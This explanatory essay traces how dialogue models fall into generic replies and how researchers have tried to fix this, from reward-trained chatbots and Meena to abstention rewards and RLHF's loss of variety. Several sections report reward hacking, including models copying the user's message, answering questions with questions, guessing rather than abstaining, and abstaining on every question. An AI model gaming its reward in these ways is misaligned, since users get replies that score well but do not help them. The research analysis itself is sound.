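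In 2016, training dialogue models with real users seemed impractical. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* describes doing so over thousands of turns as prohibitively expensive, and the dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* calls human rewards costly and hard to scale. The dissertation instead proposes using a discriminator's output as the reward.

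## What did the penalties push models to do instead?

When dull replies are penalised, training moves the model towards whichever other replies earn the highest reward, and these may be no more useful to the person reading them. The samples that Li and colleagues published in 2016 include several such replies, and later rewards produced others.

### Loops and returned questions

Li and colleagues added the information flow reward partly to stop loops. It penalises an agent for repeating its own previous turn. In one of their examples, the MMI model talks to itself, one agent says "See you later", and both agents then keep repeating that line.

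The penalty did not prevent a longer loop. One agent asks the other's name and hears "Daniel." It asks "How old are you?" and gets the reply "Twelve. What's your name?" The first agent then answers "Daniel," and the two keep repeating the same three lines, swapping roles each time.

Neither agent gives the same line in two consecutive turns of its own, so the information flow reward has nothing to penalise. An agent repeats one of its own lines only after six turns of conversation, and the training conversations had at most five, so comparing each turn with all of that agent's earlier turns would not have caught the loop during training. Comparing each turn with both agents' earlier turns could have caught it, because one agent repeats the other's "Daniel." after three turns.

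Li and colleagues attribute the loop to the model reading only the last two turns. If the decoder always gives the same reply to the same two turns, as beam search does, the conversation must repeat forever once any pair of consecutive turns recurs. The loop would also have reached the maximum of seven turns in their test of conversation length, because it contains no dull phrase and no immediate repetition.

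They also noticed that the model tended to end its turn with a question and hand the conversation back. They print nine sample replies from each model, and four of the new model's end in a question, compared with one of the MMI model's. Sometimes the question adds something useful, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" But when asked "What's your full name?", the new model replied "What's yours?", and it answered "We'd have to talk to him" with "About what?"

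"What's yours?" probably does well on all three parts of the reward. It invites a name rather than a dull answer, it is unlikely to repeat the agent's previous turn, and it makes a question about something personal easier to guess. The reward doesn't measure whether the agent answered the question. The reply is also fairly generic, since it would work equally well after a question about someone's job or favourite film.

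### Repeating the message

A reward for relevance can replace generic replies with a different kind of bad reply. Zhang and colleagues tried to train DialoGPT by policy gradient, using the reverse model's score as the reward, as well as for re-ranking. The reward on held-out data rose steadily, but training easily ended in a model that repeated the user's message.

Mutual information shows why this pays. Averaged over all messages and replies, it equals

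$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the message that remains once the reply is known. A copy leaves none, so mutual information reaches its maximum, *H*(*X*). In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, copying would give 6.9, while the more specific replies guaranteed only 4.6.

People often reuse words from the message they are answering, so a reverse model trained on Reddit conversations has probably learned to predict that some of a reply's words also appear in the message, and in a copied reply all of them do. Writing the message backwards would also identify it perfectly, but the reverse model could not decode such a reply.

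Copying is still more attractive because Zhang and colleagues use the message's probability under the reverse model as the reward, not the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a message has ten tokens and a good reply lets the reverse model predict each with a probability of 0.2. The whole message then has a probability of about one in ten million. If a copy raises the probability per token to 0.9, the message has a probability of 35%, and the reward is over three million times as large as for the good reply.

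They suspect that transformers get stuck in poor solutions because they can represent so much, whereas the same kind of training had worked for earlier recurrent networks. But by their own account the copying model maximises mutual information, so copying is a good solution to the problem they set, and a stronger network may find it more easily. The earlier systems also used different rewards. AIM combined mutual information with a discriminator, which should penalise copies, and Li and colleagues' coherence reward included the ordinary probability of the reply. Re-ranking avoided copying because it could only choose among 16 replies sampled from a model that had not learned to copy.

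### Learning the reward from people

If hand-written rewards invite shortcuts, one alternative is to learn the reward from human conversation. *Teaching Machines to Converse* describes adversarial training, in which the reward is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply.

An ideal discriminator shown equal numbers of human and generated replies would give the reply *Y* a score of

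$$D(X,Y) = \frac{p(Y|X)}{p(Y|X) + q(Y|X)}$$

where *p* is the human distribution and *q* the model's. If people answer a question about their name with "I don't know" 2% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time, the reply scores 0.04. Once the model's share has fallen to 2%, the score is 0.5, the same as for any other reply given at the human rate. The reward therefore penalises overuse of the phrase rather than the phrase itself. It would penalise "What's yours?" in the same way if the model began to overuse that.

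This works only if the discriminator keeps learning along with the model. Against a fixed discriminator, the best policy is again to give the single highest-scoring reply every time.

Jaques and colleagues later used signs such as sentiment and laughter in conversations as rewards, along with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dull replies seldom make anyone laugh, so rewarding laughter discourages them without a list of phrases to penalize. But a reply can get a laugh without being true or relevant, and a model could learn to repeat a stock joke instead of an evasive reply.

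The penalty limits how far this can go. Suppose the original model tells a certain joke in 0.1% of its replies, and the joke earns a reward of 1 more than any other reply. Under a Kullback–Leibler penalty with weight β = 1, the best policy uses the joke in only about 0.3% of replies. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, that share rises to 13%, which would make the joke a new generic reply.

### Claims the model cannot support

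When asked "Do you play football?", Li and colleagues' MMI model answered "No, i don't" and their new model answered "Yes. I love football!" The second answer is livelier and gives a partner more to respond to. It is also false when a computer program says it, although a model trained on subtitles is only imitating film characters. None of the three rewards penalizes a claim for being false.

The same difficulty arises when the MMI model is asked for its full name and answers "I have no idea". That reply is on Li and colleagues' list of dull phrases, which does not distinguish an evasion from an honest answer by a model with no name. In Grice's terms, a reward based on this list penalises violations of Quantity but not of Quality.

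Two sample replies do not show that the new model made more false claims overall, and Li and colleagues did not measure this. Factual questions are easier to study because they have known answers, so researchers can count how often a model is right, is wrong, or abstains (declines to answer).

### Why grading rewards a guess

By 2025, researchers were worried that language models said "I don't know" too rarely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blamed hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, on the way the field trains and tests its models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

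Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, so even a randomly guessed birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scale suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

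They contrast this with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a single additional test can discourage because the opening word hardly affects any other score. A single test that rewards honest uncertainty has to compete with many others that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the existing tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and 0 points for "I don't know". Answering is worthwhile when

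$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2) and 9 for 90%.

The argument concerns incentives and leaves open how a model would respond to different ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. In their later case study, four frontier models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a model that always abstained.

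### Giving credit for abstention

Other researchers have changed the training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. For comparison, they also trained with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of policy gradient. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, the binary reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With the three-valued reward, training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

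The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The researchers tested the model both from memory and with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct, from memory | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with documents | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
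| Likelihood of the right answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When the model answered from memory, the binary reward eliminated abstentions, which had made up 15.4% of replies. Correct answers rose by only 2.7 points and wrong ones by 12.7, so most of the replies that replaced "I don't know" were wrong. When the model had documents to consult, the same reward raised correct answers by 11.5 points and reduced wrong ones by 4. Penalising abstention can therefore also teach a model to find answers it would otherwise have missed.

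Under the three-valued reward, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only when *p* is above 50%. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which change this threshold to 25% and 75%. With documents, as the threshold rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%.

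Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward of 0 for abstaining, which had the best "truthfulness" score. But by default that score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also what the neutral reward measures. If each wrong answer lost the model 3 points, as Kalai and colleagues' formula requires for a confidence threshold of 75%, the model rewarded with 0.5 for abstaining would score higher than the neutral-reward model, with 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6.

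### "I don't know" as a stock reply again

Rewarding abstention can bring back the original problem of generic replies. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the three-valued reward often made a model abstain far too much early in training. In the most severe case, Llama soon abstained on every question. All the answers in each group then earned the same reward, which left no differences to learn from, and training stopped.

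They trace this to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Most of the groups that influence abstention are of this kind, and in each of them abstaining earns an above-average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the problem. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's adjusted reward is √7, or about 2.65, however small the credit for abstaining. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would receive the same adjusted reward.

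Gao and colleagues' own reward depends on whether any answer in the group is correct. If one is, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In a first stage, half the training questions use a binary reward instead, to encourage the model to try. (When all of them did, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never recovered, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.)

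They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The results below are for new questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Llama correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
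| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

With the binary reward, Qwen stopped abstaining, and its correct answers rose by 14 points and its wrong answers by 18.5. This suggests that some of its original abstentions were evasions and others were justified.

Gao and colleagues regard the drop in correct answers under the three-valued reward as excessive caution. But some drop is expected, because a model with a 40% chance of being right on a question maximizes that reward by abstaining, which gives up some correct answers. KARL's reward favors answering at a lower chance of success. In a group of eight where the other seven are all attempts of equal quality, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once its chance of being right exceeds about 20%.

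Which method is better therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If each wrong answer cancels out a correct one, KARL scores 26.0 with Llama and the three-valued reward scores 23.4. With Qwen, KARL scores 2.1 and the three-valued reward 6.8. Gao and colleagues use another formula, which also penalises models that abstain often, and KARL does better by that measure with both models.

Teaching abstention by example can fail more badly. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which replaces the correct answers to questions a model cannot answer with "I don't know" and trains on the result by likelihood. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

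Others have adjusted the credit for abstaining. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies it during training, using the model's sampled answers to a question to estimate its confidence. This method did better than the fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets and preserved the original accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

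### Can a model tell when it does not know?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this, arguing that a language model has no way to detect when it lacks grounds for a statement, so it cannot tell when to abstain. On this view, "I don't know" is another sequence of words that a model learns to produce in certain contexts, and better grading may reduce some errors but cannot remove their source.

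The experiments are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this objection. Wei and colleagues' model abstained on 24.0% of the full set of CRAG questions, but on 84.5% of a subset that almost no method answered correctly. It had learned to abstain mostly where it would have been wrong. To do that, it needed some usable signal of difficulty, whether or not having that signal counts as knowing what it knows.

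A weaker version of this claim has better support. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested stated thresholds on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Offering the models a phrase for abstaining affected how often they abstained far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have led to more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points.

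Without the extra line, the higher threshold even lowered abstentions by 5.5 points. Up to 40% of one version's decisions were inconsistent, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one. When Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold still barely affected their decisions, so estimating confidence was not the only difficulty.

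Moon had more success applying the threshold outside the model. He asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld answers whose probability was below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this scored better than the "I abstain" line when the conversion was fitted on questions from the same dataset. At 75%, it scored worse than that line when the conversion was fitted on a different dataset. The models' judgements of their own answers contain useful information, but probabilities calibrated on one kind of question may be misleading on another.

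All of these methods need questions with known answers, which most conversation lacks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is less suited to open-ended text. Kalai and colleagues note that a speaker can also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. If a user asks a chatbot for its full name and it replies "What's yours?", it might be avoiding a false answer or just keeping the conversation going. A reward based on the reply alone would be the same in both cases.

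## Did larger models and training on human preferences end the problem?

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google described Meena, a chatbot trained by likelihood alone, with no reward, whose replies were far more specific than those of earlier neural models. They trained the model, which had 2.6 billion parameters, on 867 million replies from public social media, each with up to seven preceding turns.

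They also introduced a measure that penalizes generic replies, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. SSA is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

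To show why sensibleness alone was not enough, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They tested it on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations.

| Source of replies | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

GenericBot made sense more often than DialoGPT. The researchers tested a 762-million-parameter version of DialoGPT and did not re-rank its replies, because the reverse model was not public. Only 69% of people's replies were specific, so a model that imitated people perfectly would still give many vague replies.

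In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, the full version of Meena had an SSA (the average of sensibleness and specificity) of 79%, compared with 48% for DialoGPT and 86% for people. Since sensibleness cannot exceed 100%, at least 58% of Meena's turns must have been specific, compared with 75% of people's turns.

### What Meena's success depended on

Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions of Meena that differed in size, design and training time but used the same data and decoding method. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in live conversation, and for 94% of the variation in specificity on the fixed set. The better a version predicted human replies, the more specific its own replies were. This agrees with Khayrallah and Sedoc's finding that a poorly fitted model is much more likely to rank "I don't know" above the human reply.

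The data and the decoding probably helped too. Before training, the researchers deleted every message that occurred more than 100 times, along with all the replies below it. This must have removed most stock replies. The filter resembles Csaky and colleagues', but uses only frequency. The researchers didn't train a version on unfiltered data, so the filter's effect is unknown.

The researchers generated replies with a method they called sample-and-rank, in which the model draws 20 complete replies at random and the system returns the one with the highest probability. They sampled at a temperature of 0.88. The temperature divides the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities, so a value below 1 slightly favours common words.

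Beam search on an equally good version of the model still gave poor results. For "Why do you like the ocean?", three of its ten best replies were variants of "Why don't you like the ocean?" and the other seven were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, the smell of the sea and a childhood in the desert. So the most likely replies were still poor even with a larger and better-trained model, and Meena's success depended on limiting the search for them.

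The more samples this method draws, the closer it comes to such a search. In the earlier example with the 98 names, "I don't know" is the most likely reply, so the method returns it whenever it is among the samples. At a temperature of 1, this happens 2% of the time with one sample, 33% with 20 and 99.97% with 400. In the experiments, 20 samples raised SSA by about 10 points over a single sample, but 400 made replies less sensible and added little specificity. The filter may explain why 400 samples did not bring back the stock replies, since it left few of them in the data.

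The basic version of Meena also repeated its earlier turns towards the end of about a third of conversations. When one user asked about several places and then accused it of lying, it kept answering that it would love to go to Japan. The researchers added a rule that discards any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, which raised SSA from 74% to 79%.

*LaMDA* (2022), which describes a later Google dialogue model, cites GenericBot's 70% as a warning against rewarding generic replies. Its quality score adds a third judgement, interestingness, because sensibleness and specificity were no longer enough to measure quality as models improved. The paper also measures safety and whether known sources support a reply, since models of the time often produced plausible but false statements.

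### What a preference reward does to variety

The chat assistants that followed added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from people's choices. Developers first train a model to assign high likelihood to examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model from the first step.

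If π₀ is that starting model, or reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_Y \pi(Y)\,r(Y) - \beta\sum_Y \pi(Y)\log\frac{\pi(Y)}{\pi_0(Y)}$$

for each message. The best policy has the form that Korbak and colleagues gave,

$$\pi^*(Y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(Y)\,e^{r(Y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this for *r*(*Y*) and substitute the result into the objective:

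$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. For any two replies, *Z* cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(Y_1)}{\pi^*(Y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(Y_1)}{\pi_0(Y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(Y_1)-r(Y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two replies have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and receive the same reward, the first remains twice as likely as the second. If one reply's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.1, that reply's odds against the other grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000.

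The names example shows how this affects generic replies and variety. The table gives the best policy for β = 0.1 under three rewards.

| Reward | "I don't know" | "Robert" | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 for every name, 0 for "I don't know" | 0.0001% | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| The same, but 1.5 for "Robert" | Under 0.0001% | 60% | 0.4% |
| The same, but 2 for "Robert" | Under 0.0001% | 99.6% | 0.005% |

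Penalizing the empty reply removes it almost completely and leaves the names as varied as before. But if people slightly prefer one name, the model gives that name nearly every time. Reward-based training can therefore stop a model from giving the same empty reply to every message, but also make it give the same good reply each time a particular message is repeated.

Researchers describe this result in seemingly opposite ways. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives some probability to every reply that the reference model could produce. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the objective itself causes collapse, because small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Both are right about the mathematics, but someone who samples a few replies is unlikely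 to see one with a probability of one in a million, so the second description is closer to what users would see.

The latter paper also points out that when every correct answer to a question earns the same reward, training keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, so a rare correct answer stays just as rare relative to a common one. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this, because its weight, β, cancels out of the ratio of the two probabilities.

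### Less variety for the same message

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the two kinds of variety separately. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by maximising the likelihood of about 120,000 human summaries and then by RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model, at a temperature of 1.

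Kirk and colleagues measured variety per input by comparing the 16 summaries of one post, and variety across inputs by comparing one summary from each post. Variety across inputs would be low if a model wrote the same thing about every post. For both, they used the number of different word sequences, similarity of meaning, and how often sentences contradicted or implied one another.

On the first two measures, RLHF greatly reduced variety per input and reduced variety across inputs much less. The third measure showed no meaningful difference in either kind of variety. So the model trained on preferences wrote similar summaries each time it read the same post, but still wrote different summaries of different posts. Kirk and colleagues interpret the small loss across inputs as a tendency to write in one style whatever the post.

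That loss of variety across inputs appeared only when the researchers trained the model on the reward, so the reward model alone does not explain it. When they instead drew 16 summaries from the likelihood-trained model and kept the one with the highest reward, variety across inputs on the first two measures was about the same as without the reward, or higher.

When Kirk and colleagues increased β to keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, the reference model, variety per input fell further, and so did the quality of the summaries. According to the formula, the best policy for a larger β should be closer to the reference model, so this result suggests that real training does not end at the formula's optimum.

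They also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspected that their measures, which other researchers had designed for outputs of about a sentence, did not work on these longer answers. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because following instructions is much closer to what a chat assistant does than summarising Reddit posts is.

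RLHF reduced variety but gave better results. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the RLHF model's outputs above those of the likelihood-trained model on both tasks. RLHF's advantage was largest on instructions with several steps, which were the least like the training data.

### Raters prefer familiar text

When two replies earn equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same, so a model could keep much of its variety if people rated all good replies equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people don't, because they tend to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things they have seen before and are quicker to believe what is easy to read. If raters share these tendencies, typical answers earn more reward than unusual ones that are just as good.

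The researchers wrote the reward as

$$r(Y) = r_{\text{true}}(Y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(Y)$$

plus noise, where *r*_true is how good the reply really is and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(Y) \propto \pi_0(Y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(Y)/\beta}$$

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, which widens the gap between likely and rare replies. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a reply that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes about 104 times as likely.

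*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The study formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. It then checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model, which has learned only to predict text, was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α is 0.57 ± 0.07 with one large base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

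This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but some of the preference may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so the ratio of 104 to 1 illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of its effect.

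The bias could also favour generic replies directly, because few replies are more familiar than "I don't know". But raters probably usually find an empty answer so much less useful that *r*_true outweighs its familiarity. The bias matters most when many answers are equally good, as with jokes, stories and names.

Their remedy changes the request rather than the training. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with their probabilities, and can then pick one. The researchers think a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, while a model asked for several jokes with their probabilities will most likely give a varied list. They tested models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean the outputs differ more in meaning.

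| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list without probabilities produced most of the gain in every task, from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes. Human raters saw a similar pattern in the jokes. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with lists that included probabilities.

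*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities. It compares asking for answers with probabilities to a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. The probabilities therefore seem less important than asking for several answers at once.

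The models could still produce varied answers after preference training. RLHF had changed which answer came first, but the others remained available, much as the 2015 subtitle model had specific replies further down its N-best list.

### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared replies across models as well as within each one. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, each with many reasonable answers. They found that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different developers give similar replies.

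In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The Decoder reports that the 1,250 answers formed only two dominant clusters. According to the blog post *The Hivemind of Language Models*, nearly every model called time either a river or a weaver. The models used sampling, with a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9, so beam search did not cause the repetition.

This is one of the 100 prompts in the main analysis, and probably a striking one. The newsletter *AI keeps getting smarter but it's starting to think alike* gives a broader figure from the same research, with one model's answers to the same request having a similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. How much of this is excessive depends on how varied people's answers would be. Many people would also compare time to a river, though probably few would compare it to a weaver.

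Repetition within one model could come from its own preference training, but similarity between different companies' models needs some shared cause. Raters everywhere may prefer familiar text, which would push separate models towards the same typical answers. Overlapping training data could have the same effect, and so could training one model on another's outputs. The similarity alone is not enough to identify the cause.

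"Time is a river" is a different kind of failure from "I don't know". It answers the request, and it would make no sense as a reply to a question about someone's job. The evidence suggests that large models trained on preferences have mostly stopped giving the same empty reply to different messages, although none of these studies counts stock replies in current assistants. The models still give a narrow range of good replies to the same message.

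Generic replies can still appear when a model imitates an ordinary person. In *Verbalized Sampling*, models played people being asked to donate to charity. With ordinary prompts, they often produced repetitive filler, such as repeated greetings at the end of a conversation. Asking for several candidate replies at each turn made the replies more substantive and brought the donations closer to those of real participants.

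### Rewarding variety

If the usual reward makes good replies alike, researchers can change the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which follows from the ratio between two replies. They are equally likely under the best policy when

$$r(Y_2) - r(Y_1) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_0(Y_1)}{\pi_0(Y_2)}$$

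MARA picks a good reply that the reference model already finds likely, then raises the rewards of the other good replies so that training favors them all equally. If two good replies have equal rewards but reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the rarer one needs an extra 0.07 when β = 0.1. Bad replies receive no bonus, so the model does not learn to give unusual replies regardless of quality. The paper reports more variety without a loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

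Applied to the names, the method would make every name equally likely, even if people in the data used some far more often than others. That may suit a search for new molecules, but in conversation it could be as unnatural as always answering "Robert", since people give some answers more often than others.

Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that, under an ordinary reward, the penalty has to counter the pressure towards a single outcome, and developers must tune it carefully. They say that dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome makes the reward itself favour a spread of good outcomes, so the penalty only has to keep the model near its starting point.

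Other methods work on the preference data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several from 2025. DivPO keeps high-quality but rare answers when selecting training examples, Chung and colleagues give unusual answers more weight in the objective, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods resemble the reweighted training that Liu and colleagues used against generic replies in 2018. However, they compare answers to the same prompt, whereas the older method also counted how often a reply occurred across the whole dataset.

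Likelihood training may also be a remedy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines collapse as producing outputs that are more alike than those in a target collection. By the same comparison, some models were too varied. Further likelihood training on examples moved both the collapsed and the overly varied models towards the target, as the theory predicts.

### Does an assistant need variety?

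Low variety arguably does little harm in an assistant. Adiwardana and colleagues chose not to measure it because the first reply matters most in conversation, and a user normally sees only one. Someone who asks how to remove a wine stain wants the best method, and gains nothing if the next person gets a different one. Consistency also makes an assistant easier to test and trust. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random and unhelpful answers, and Kirk and colleagues' less varied model was also the better one.

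This case is strongest for questions with one best answer and much weaker for creative work. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that preference training makes outputs sound the same and damages creative writing, and it mentions models that refused to write poems without rhyme. A user who asks for an unrhymed poem and receives a rhymed one gets a worse answer, even if they ask only once.

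The problem can also harm a group even when each member benefits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, which a writer who sees only one story cannot notice.

Variety is useful even when answers are either right or wrong. On hard problems, developers often let a model try several times and keep an attempt that passes a check, but this helps little if the model makes the same mistake each time. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training on checkable rewards often raises the success rate of a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. It proposes replacing the usual penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model.

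An assistant could meet much of the objection to low variety by giving one standard answer by default and others on request. Simple requests for lists have worked, which suggests that the models of 2025 could do this for jokes and stories. It may be harder for opinions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026) treats a model's collapse onto a default answer as a separate problem from users losing the ability to steer it towards other perspectives.
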